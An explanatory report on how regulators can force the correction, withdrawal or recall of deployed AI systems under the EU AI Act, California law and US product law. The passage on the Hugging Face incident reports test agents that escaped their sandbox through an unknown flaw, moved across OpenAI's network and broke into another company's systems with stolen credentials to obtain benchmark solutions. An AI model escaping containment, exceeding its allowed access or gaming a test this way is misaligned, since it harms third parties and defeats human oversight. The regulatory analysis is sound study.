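# Whether regulatory non-compliance can be used to correct or withdraw deployed AI systems

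## What it means to correct an AI system through regulation

Governments regulate AI systems partly by setting conditions that a system must meet before it reaches the public, and partly by acting against deployed systems, which are those that people outside the developer can use or are affected by. Such action usually starts from non-compliance, meaning that a company or other organisation has failed to meet a regulatory duty. An authority that can show this failure may demand a repair, limit the system's use or order it off the market. Whether enforcement can reliably correct a deployed system is as much a technical question as a legal one, because an order has no effect on the system until someone alters, blocks or removes the software.

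Suppose a regional welfare agency screens applications for sickness benefit with an AI system licensed from a software company. After an update, the system begins to flag claims as probable fraud whenever the medical certificate comes from a small clinic. Caseworkers have a few minutes per file and mostly follow the flag, so they refuse several hundred valid claims. An official at the national supervisory body reads the complaints and wants to stop the screening this week, but the system's bad performance alone doesn't give her the power to do so. She needs a legal ground for intervening, such as a broken rule, and a corresponding power to act.

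In the European Union, the first law to consult is the AI Act, the general law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by risk. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a system that flags sickness-benefit applications for possible fraud is "high-risk", the class with the heaviest duties short of a ban. It stays in that class even if a human case handler takes over after the flag, because the flag influences who faces delay, suspension or refusal. A tool that only translates the same applications is exempt.

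At the end of 2026 the official would still be too early to rely on the high-risk duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies them to this kind of system from 2 December 2027. A system that a public authority is already using by then has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly in the meantime. She would instead have to search other law, such as data protection, equal treatment or the benefits statute itself.

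### Duties bind organisations

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider under the Act as a person, company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except for purely personal activity. In the invented case, the software company is the provider and the welfare agency is the deployer. The system itself owes no duties, and no authority can fine it or summon it to a hearing. The official therefore has to turn "the system rejects valid claims" into a statement about someone's conduct or product, such as that the company released an update that falls short of the Act's accuracy requirements, or that the agency gave its caseworkers no real chance to overrule a flag.

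Regulation sometimes cannot correct an AI system, because the system can behave badly even when everyone around it did what the law asked. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that this will happen more often. According to the paper, regulation assumes that the people inside a regulated organisation know the risks of their activity and can control them. This assumption still holds, at least formally, when a system only advises and a human decides, though the organisation must still stop its staff from rubber-stamping the advice. It fits AI agents less well, because the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means, which may surprise everyone, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform in July 2026. Treating the agent like an employee or a machine does not fully solve the problem, since legal responsibility for either depends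 on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the organisation took.

The objection is weaker against correction than against blame. The European Union's Market Surveillance Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), governs official checks on goods and, through the AI Act, on AI systems. It defines non-compliance as any failure to comply with any requirement, whether or not anyone foresaw the failure. Authorities must also act when a product is liable to compromise its users' health or safety. Officials can therefore often require a repair without first determining who was careless. Foreseeability still matters when legislators make it part of the duty, as the European Union did in its 2026 ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images. If a system is not intended for that purpose, its provider breaks the rule only if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible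 and reasonable safeguards are missing.

### Model, system and service

"The AI" in the welfare office is at least three things, often controlled by different companies. The first may be a general-purpose model, which can perform many kinds of task and that other companies build on. Suppose that here it reads the scanned medical certificates. The second is the AI system, which is the screening product. It combines the model with instructions, a fraud threshold and connections to the agency's records. The Act calls a company that builds a model into a system a downstream provider. The third is the service through which the agency reaches the product, typically an account on computers that the software company runs or rents. Article 3 does not define a service in this sense, but the service matters in practice because whoever runs the computers can change or switch off the system for every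 customer at once.

Each layer may need its own order. If the model misreads certificates printed in an unusual format, only its developer can retrain it, though the software company might work around the fault. If the company set the fraud threshold too low, it can correct that in an afternoon. If the agency is using the product for a benefit it wasn't designed to handle, the software may need no change, but the agency has to stop using it for that benefit. The reach of a prohibition also depends on the layer it applies to. A prohibition on the agency leaves every other agency with the same faulty product, while one on the software company covers all its customers. A ban on the underlying model would also halt translation tools and tutoring apps that use it, even though nothing is wrong with them.

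Choosing the right addressee takes knowledge that is scattered along the chain. As Reed and colleagues describe it, the original developer knows the model's limits and failure modes but not how others will use it. The firms that adapt it are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they prepare it for the settings in which harm occurs. The organisation at the end knows its own use best and may never hear of weaknesses that others found earlier. Some faults arise only from the interaction of parts that each worked alone, and an order to a single company may then miss the cause. (The roles can also merge. A ministry that commissions its own screening system and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer.)

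### Corrective action, restriction, withdrawal and recall

Corrective action is the broadest of the terms. In the European Union's Market Surveillance Regulation, it means anything a company does to end non-compliance, whether an authority required it or the company acted voluntarily. This report also uses the term for steps that remove a risk when nobody has broken a rule. The Regulation's examples include repairing the product, attaching warnings, setting conditions for its sale, withdrawing it, recalling it, destroying it and making it inoperable. Authorities may require milder measures, such as warnings and conditions, only if the danger is limited to certain circumstances or users.

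A restriction leaves the system available but limits who may use it, where, and for what. For example, the official could let the agency keep using the screening system to sort paperwork but not to score claims for fraud.

The AI Act defines the two stronger measures, withdrawal and recall. Article 3(17), in the European Commission's text, defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Withdrawal stops new supply but doesn't affect existing users, so the welfare agency could keep rejecting claims with the copy it already has. Recall would apply to the agency's copy, because Article 3(16) defines it as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use once deployers have it.

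The older Market Surveillance Regulation defines recall only as the return of a product from its end user, and the Commission's first draft of the AI Act in 2021 also covered only return to the provider. Return suits physical products, but a hosted AI system has nothing to send back. The Act's final definition, in Article 3(16), also includes disabling a system, so a provider can carry out a recall by closing an account. Someone who uses a chatbot privately is not a deployer, so on a literal reading Article 3(16) might not cover a system offered only to such people, though the Market Surveillance Regulation's definition does extend to consumers. In US vehicle law, a recall can be a repair by software update while the car stays with its owner.

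These terms come from EU law on the safety of goods, as do most of the procedures and powers behind them. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) traces the model to a 1985 Council resolution on a "New Approach" to technical rules, which the EU extended in 2008 as the New Legislative Framework. Legislators write essential requirements, standards bodies supply technical detail, and manufacturers in most cases assess their own products, attach the CE mark and sell. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) contrasts this with medicines, which a public authority assesses. A regime that lets companies assess their own products depends heavily on being able to pull those products back later. Nannini and colleagues, in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), call the AI Act a module of this framework, and Article 74(1) of the Act extends the word "product" in the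 Market Surveillance Regulation to include AI systems. This gave the drafters a tested set of powers, but they applied it to a new task, since, as *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out, recurrent references to fundamental rights are unusual in product law. A laboratory that can measure whether a kettle overheats has no comparable instrument for detecting an unfair refusal of sickness benefit. The framework may change soon, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that the Commission is reviewing it, together with the rules on standards and market surveillance, for a planned "European product act".

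### Correction, punishment and compensation

People who say that a regulator should "do something" about a harmful system may want correction, punishment or compensation. Correction changes what the system does from now on. Punishment imposes a penalty on the company for what it did, and compensation pays the people harmed for their losses. The law handles the three separately, and one can happen without the others.

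The European Union's 2026 amendments separate correction from punishment in the rules for operators that the European Commission's AI Office supervises directly. When the Office finds non-compliance, it orders the necessary measures where relevant and sets a reasonable period for them. It can also impose a fine, but does not have to. If the company then fails to carry out the order, the Office can impose periodic penalty payments. These build up daily, and each day's payment is capped at 5 per cent of average daily income or worldwide annual turnover. Their purpose is to make delay more expensive than compliance, although they resemble punishment. A company can also offer commitments during the proceedings. If the Office accepts them and makes them binding, it declares that there are no further grounds for action, and the system may change without a finding of guilt or a fine.

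A company can also pay a fine for last year's conduct and leave the software as it was, unless a separate order requires a change. The Office's fines and penalty payments go into the EU's general budget, and none of the corrective measures listed in the Market Surveillance Regulation involves paying people who were harmed. In the welfare case, even a perfect repair in June would not help the applicants whom the agency refused in April. The agency would have to reopen their files, or a court would have to order it to, under rules that have little to do with AI.

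### Six steps from breach to verified repair

For an authority to force a correction, six things have to happen.

1. There must be a legal trigger. Somebody has breached a duty that already applies, or the law lets the authority act on the risk alone.
2. The authority must detect the problem. Each applicant sees one refusal, and the pattern appears only to someone who can compare files from many clinics.
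3. It must prove what it suspects, well enough to withstand a challenge. Here that means showing that the update, rather than careless staff or a real wave of forged certificates, explains the refusals.
4. It must issue an order to a party that is able to act on it. Under the European Union's Market Surveillance Regulation the order has to state its exact grounds, and the company normally gets at least ten working days to respond beforehand. An official who wants to stop the screening this week would have to rely on the exception for urgent cases.
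5. Somebody must execute the order, by restoring the old version, shipping a new one or cutting off access, and must do so wherever the faulty version is running.
6. The authority must verify the result. The Regulation requires procedures for checking that a company has taken the corrective action, which is a lower bar than checking that the action worked. The software company could install its patch on time while the agency went on refusing valid claims.

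A failure at any of the six steps is enough to leave the system unchanged. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, only about 53 per cent of cases would end in a verified correction. The 90 per cent figure is invented, and real steps are not independent (an authority that detects problems late will usually have worse evidence too), but the process can fail often even when each step usually succeeds.

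According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, providers that have reason to consider that a high-risk system does not conform to the Act must act immediately, without waiting for an order. They must bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the deployers. This saves the authority a great deal of work when the provider is honest and attentive, but helps much less when the provider has not noticed the fault or disputes that there is one.

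Correcting a system through regulation takes time, and the system usually keeps running meanwhile. Reed and colleagues conclude that supervision after the event becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI, and they want regulators to move from reacting to active oversight. Their conclusion is strongest for agents that can finish a harmful action before anyone notices it. Correction after the fact is better suited to a screening system that makes the same mistake every working day, because each week the authority cuts from the process spares the next group of applicants.

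## When misbehaviour counts as a breach

What an authority must show before it can order anything depends on the country and the product. It may have to show that the system fails a technical requirement, that its paperwork is missing, or that it endangers people despite meeting every requirement. In other cases it must show a safety defect in a vehicle, a developer's failure to follow a procedure, or, under general law, conduct that deceives or endangers the public. The same faulty output can meet only one of these tests.

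### Failing a product requirement

The AI Act sets requirements that high-risk systems themselves must meet. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, including by disregarding its output or stopping it. An authority checks the system against these requirements, so it need not show that anyone was harmed, and harm alone does not establish a breach.

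In the welfare agency example, suppose the instructions declare that the system wrongly flags 2 per cent of valid claims, but after the update it flags 30 per cent of valid claims from small clinics. The official would have a strong case once Article 15 applies, because the product no longer performs as its provider declared. Suppose instead that there was no update and the system flags 2 per cent of valid claims from every kind of clinic. In an agency with 50,000 valid claims a year, that puts a thousand people under suspicion wrongly, but the product still performs as declared. The official would have to argue that 2 per cent is not "appropriate" for sickness benefit, and the Act gives no figure she could cite.

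This test suits AI agents poorly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor measures of whether an agent does its job, although robustness comes closest. They open with a vending machine that Anthropic let its Claude model run at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters. The agent lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An examiner can mark a fraud flag right or wrong, but a month of running a shop is harder to judge, because each discount may look like a reasonable answer to the customer who asked for it. Article 15 would not cover this agent anyway, because the Act does not class running a vending machine as a high-risk use.

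The requirements also do not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for every use that makes a system high-risk, such as welfare, hiring or schooling. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices or lifts, they start on 2 August 2028. The Act's bans on certain practices already apply, as do its duties for general-purpose models, which the AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that rules requiring certain systems to tell users they are dealing with AI began on the same day.

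### Missing or faulty papers

Under Article 83 of the Act, the system's behaviour does not matter at all. The European Commission's *Article 83* page lists seven formal faults:

- a CE mark that the provider attached in breach of the rules
- no CE mark
- no EU declaration of conformity
- an incorrect declaration of conformity
- no registration in the EU database
- no authorised representative, where the Act requires one
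- no available technical documentation

The authority tells the provider to correct the fault within a set period. If the fault persists, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system, or ensure that it is recalled or withdrawn.

An exam-monitoring product that accuses innocent students of cheating meets this test if its provider cannot produce the technical documentation, but not if the documentation is complete. Article 83 will probably appeal to authorities that strongly suspect a problem but have little evidence, since looking for a document takes an afternoon and measuring bias may take months. However, the provider can correct the breach by supplying the document, while the product continues to accuse innocent students. The article addresses the product's behaviour only when the provider cannot complete the documentation honestly, for instance because it never ran the tests that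 the documentation has to describe.

### Danger without a broken rule

Article 82 applies when an authority has evaluated an AI system under the procedure in Article 79 and found that it complies. If the system still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another protected public interest, the authority requires the company responsible to remove that risk.

Software that ranks emergency calls by urgency is high-risk under the Act. Such a system might meet its declared accuracy, let dispatchers overrule it and have a complete file, yet give low priority to overdoses from a new street drug because they begin with mild symptoms. Arguably nobody has failed a requirement, but the authority can still demand a change under Article 82. It could not use that article against a general chatbot that gave the same callers the same false reassurance, because the article covers only high-risk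 systems. Authorities will therefore have little occasion to use Articles 82 and 83 until the postponed duties apply.

Under the US National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a manufacturer must notify owners and remedy a vehicle that has a safety-related defect, even if the vehicle meets every federal standard. The defect must create an unreasonable risk of accidents. In a 1975 case against General Motors, a federal appeals court held that the government can prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying the engineering cause. This helps a great deal with machine learning, where even the manufacturer may be unable to explain why the software fails.

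In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their driving software could let them roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. The software was working as Tesla had designed it, and no federal standard covered how driving software should handle stop signs. By contrast, a car whose assistant chooses needlessly long routes, or sends the owner's address book to an advertiser, has no safety defect, because neither makes a crash more likely. The vehicle safety statute also covers only vehicles and their equipment, so it gives nobody power over a coding agent.

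### Failing to follow a process

A general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can list, which makes it hard to write a product requirement for it. For the most capable models, legislators have mostly regulated how developers work.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's controls. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, notify the state of critical safety incidents, and refrain from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves a single incident in which a model contributes to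 the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

The central test under SB 53 is whether a company did what it promised. Suppose a company promises in its framework that staff will watch live every test of a model's hacking ability. If it leaves a test unattended over a weekend and an agent escapes, it has broken the promise and the law. If staff were watching and the agent escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about, the company has probably complied. A company can also promise little, because SB 53 sets the topics a framework must address but leaves most of the content to the developer.

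Article 55 of the AI Act gives companies less room to set their own test. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm across the EU market. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. Foo lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offences and AI acting outside human control among these risks. A voluntary code of practice describes in detail how to comply.

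A provider breaches Article 55 if it learns from its own tests that a model gives usable instructions for a chemical weapon and releases it without any safeguard. If a provider instead trains its model to refuse, has outside experts try to bypass the refusals, and blocks each new bypass within days, it has probably complied, even if somebody extracts a dangerous answer before a bypass is blocked.

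Under both laws, a model can therefore misbehave badly while its provider complies. They are written this way because nobody yet knows how to guarantee a model's behaviour, so requiring a guarantee would amount to a ban.

One reply is that a safeguard which keeps failing was probably inadequate. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent breaks out in one year out of ten under adequate safeguards and in six years out of ten under inadequate ones. Suppose also that the authority initially puts the chance that the safeguards are inadequate at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. A break-out in one year multiplies those odds by six, to 6 to 4, which raises the probability to 60 per cent. Break-outs in three successive years multiply the initial odds by 216, which raises the probability to about 98 per cent.

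The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, and often they are not. If eighty agents escape through the same flaw, the authority has learned of only one flaw. But if the provider knew about the flaw after the first escape and left it unfixed, that is plainly a failure to mitigate, and the authority needs no statistics to show it. A provider can also answer that it ran millions of tests, so a handful of escapes is a low rate, or that its safeguards were adequate until the models improved. Repeated failures put pressure on the provider to explain itself, but somebody still has to decide how much failure is compatible with having mitigated a risk.

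### Unfair practices and public nuisance

General law on business conduct applies to AI companies even where no statute mentions AI. California's Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code, section 17200 onwards) prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under this law, a practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and unlawful if it breaks another law. The older idea of public nuisance covers substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people. The classic cases involve smoke, polluted water and blocked roads.

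A company that advertises constant human monitoring of its agents but has none would meet the deception test. A provider that plainly warned that its chatbot makes mistakes has not deceived a user whose dinner is ruined by a bad recipe, and one ruined dinner is not a public nuisance. Most disputes over AI will fall between these cases. Because the rules are broad, a state can respond to a harm that no legislator foresaw, but a company can't easily tell in advance what the rules require, and a court may take years to decide.

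The US has a similar tool in the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the ban, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report listed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident behind those demands is the hardest test so far of when misbehaviour becomes a breach. OpenAI (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. To measure their maximum ability, it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left off the filters that guard its public products.

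The test environment had no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that let them install packages, then moved across OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold the benchmark's solutions. They broke into its production systems to get them, using stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws.

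The two companies learned about this in stages:

- **9 to 13 July.** Hugging Face later dated the hacking to these days, as the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* places the compromise of production systems between 11 and 13 July. The evaluator METR found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).
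- **16 July.** In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company announced that it had detected and contained an intrusion by autonomous agents earlier that week. It did not know whose model was behind them, and it had told law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach that day, unaware of its own part in it, according to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.
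- **19 July.** OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own network and began to revoke credentials.
- **20 July.** OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and at that point, in Willison's account, OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one.
- **21 July.** OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its security team had found the activity internally, but California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. The dates partly support both accounts. OpenAI noticed something wrong on its own network six days after the attack had ended, but it needed an exchange with Hugging Face to establish what its agents had done outside. How and when OpenAI found out matters for any duty about process,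 because a company that promised close monitoring has more to explain than one that promised periodic review.

Most of the triggers do not apply here, because the high-risk duties were not in force, a hacking benchmark is not a high-risk use, and the case did not involve a car. That leaves Article 55, SB 53 and general law. The case also differs from an ordinary product fault, since OpenAI reported on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and had never meant to release it. By the time any authority could act, the main thing to correct was how the company tested models.

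### Whether the AI Act reaches a model under test

Officials told Foo on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the European Commission before going public. Anthropic's Claude model had got into three outside organisations during tests. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. When asked about OpenAI's agents in September, a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Article 93 gives it that power.

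In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating both companies. The Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient and had sent formal requests for information. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the Commission's first such requests to developers of advanced models asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

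The legal obstacle is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development of a model before it is placed on the market or put into service (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and an agent that breaks out of a test has not been supplied to anyone. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping. He thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service.

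Bot Mutiny relays the opposite reading from a Commission official, who told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Euronews reports that the Commission compares the escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

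The comparison is a good reason to want the Act to apply, but a weaker explanation of how it does. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether a company has supplied the model, not on effects. It doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", so the Act still applies to a company that deliberately tries out a system on the public. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and OpenAI was trying to keep its models inside. Even so, it would be odd to treat an accidental release more gently than a planned trial.

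A narrower argument looks stronger. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this, because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development* as well as from its sale or use. OpenAI sells models in the EU, so it already has duties under the article.

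The exemption may also not cover every model in the test. OpenAI called only the prototype "pre-release", which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available. If it was available in the EU, the exemption would not cover its testing, because the exemption applies only before a model is placed on the market. OpenAI could answer that a version with weakened refusals is not the model it sells. The exemption still seems to cover the prototype, and it would put a company that had released nothing entirely beyond regulators' reach.

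Timing is probably a smaller problem for the Commission. The attack came about three weeks before the AI Office gained its powers, but the duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. In early December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. No authority has yet found that either company broke the Act.

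### What California pleaded

The incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, although the law covers the internal use of frontier models and OpenAI is based in California. One likely reason is that a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, whereas the agents took data and credentials. A separate category covers models that deceive their own developer, but it requires a materially increased catastrophic risk.

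OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to extend it to models in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but because the duty is only to monitor, a developer that watched carefully and missed the break-out might still comply.

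On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. This was apparently the first such suit by a US state, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites section 17200 on unfair competition and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officers have a nuisance removed. Neither the title page nor the introduction cites SB 53. SB 53 might still support the section 17200 claim, which can rest on the breach of another statute, but the state did not put it forward as a separate ground.

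The unfair competition claim is similar in substance to a claim under SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under robust monitoring, but failed to follow its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. A claim under SB 53 would depend on whether OpenAI followed its published framework. Under section 17200, Bonta can rely on any assurance OpenAI gave customers or the public, whether or not it was in the framework, and he doesn't have to show a catastrophic risk. In the nuisance claim, he also alleges that unsafe testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

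The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. SB 53 punishes a breach with a civil penalty. Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An order to change how OpenAI contains and monitors its test models would be a correction in the full sense, and it would not depend on whether the company had put a particular model on sale.

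Bonta also argues from repetition. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, how serious each case was, and whether many shared a cause. The state says it cannot find out because OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages and refused to give details of all the incidents it knows of.

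OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework to recognise when agents act against its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and would keep working with the attorney general's office.

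Both sides agree that OpenAI left off some safeguards on purpose to measure what its models could do. They disagree about whether it should have expected the result. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, and Bonta calls it entirely foreseeable. Pusateri's point about the other labs supports both positions. If every lab struggles to control its agents, OpenAI may have been no more careless than the rest, but it also had good reason to expect that its own test could go wrong.

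The objection about singling out does not apply to a suit that four advocacy groups had filed in the same court on 12 November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and relies on the Unfair Competition Law alone. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development, which goes well beyond correcting how one company runs its tests. Unlike Bonta, they must also show that the practice cost them money or property, because the law requires this of private plaintiffs.

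## Finding out through incident reports and monitoring

An authority can apply these tests only to faults it knows about. It may learn of a fault from the company, which usually has the best data and the most to lose, or from an employee, a user, a journalist or another firm whose servers were attacked. Most of the law on the subject is meant to make the company report faults itself.

### Who has to report, and how fast

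For high-risk systems, Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). Neither article will have much practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes. The National Law Review summarises the "critical safety incidents" that California's SB 53 makes reportable. The US federal vehicle regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires crash reports under an order it first issued in 2021. The table gives the order's terms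 as of June 2025.

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-market monitoring (AI Act, Article 72), from December 2027 | Provider of a high-risk system | None; monitoring is continuous | None | Nobody by default, though the authority can demand the documents | No |
| Serious incidents (AI Act, Article 73), from December 2027 | Provider of a high-risk system, in some cases the deployer | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Immediately once a causal link is reasonably likely, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred,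 which informs the Commission | No |
| Serious incidents (AI Act, Article 55) | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of the model | Under the code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| Critical safety incidents (SB 53) | Frontier developer | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer and so materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if danger is imminent | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
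| Crash reports (NHTSA order) | Manufacturers and operators that the order names | A crash within 30 seconds of the automation being in use that causes, for example, a death, hospital treatment or airbag deployment; for self-driving systems, some minor crashes too | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for minor ones | NHTSA | Yes, with some details withheld |

New York will have a shorter reporting deadline than California. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after forming a "reasonable belief" that it has occurred. A developer could therefore owe New York a report twelve days before it owes California one about the same event. Illinois has also passed a law requiring incident reports.

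Outside the US, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model (for instance, by further training) and tell the authorities. This duty depends on whether content is illegal, not whether it caused harm, so a provider must report a forbidden sentence that hurt nobody but may not have to report a biased fraud score. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, also requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident and notify the authority. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to set up a system to monitor and respond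 to safety incidents.

### From the provider's log to the authority's desk

Suppose the welfare agency installs its screening product in 2028, when Articles 72 and 73 apply to the product. Each week the agency sends the software company a file listing every fraud flag and the caseworker's final decision. One Monday an engineer notices that since the last update the product has flagged 30 per cent of valid claims from small clinics, up from 2 per cent.

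The company first has to decide whether this is a serious incident. The Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions, according to the law firm Hunton. A malfunction is reportable only if it "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the listed harms. The word "indirectly" matters here because caseworkers, rather than the system, refused the claims. Nobody died, so the question is whether the refusals breach EU duties that protect fundamental rights. If the small clinics mostly serve an ethnic minority, the answer is fairly clear under discrimination law. If they are merely small, the company's lawyers could argue either way. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many terms in the definition vague or undefined.

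If the company decides to report, it must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, or sooner if it establishes a likely link between its system and the incident before then. It may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. The Act then requires the company to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.

Under Article 73, the company may not alter the system during that investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authority. An engineer who retrains the model to see whether the fault goes away may destroy the only evidence of where it came from. The rule requires notice but not permission, so the company could send a short report and start experimenting the same day. Read literally, the rule restricts investigations but not urgent repairs, which fits the provider's separate duty to correct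 a faulty system immediately. A careful company would still notify the authority before making a repair and keep a copy of the faulty version with its settings and logs. That is easy for software it controls, but if the fault lies in a model that another firm hosts and updates, the company has no way to preserve the faulty version.

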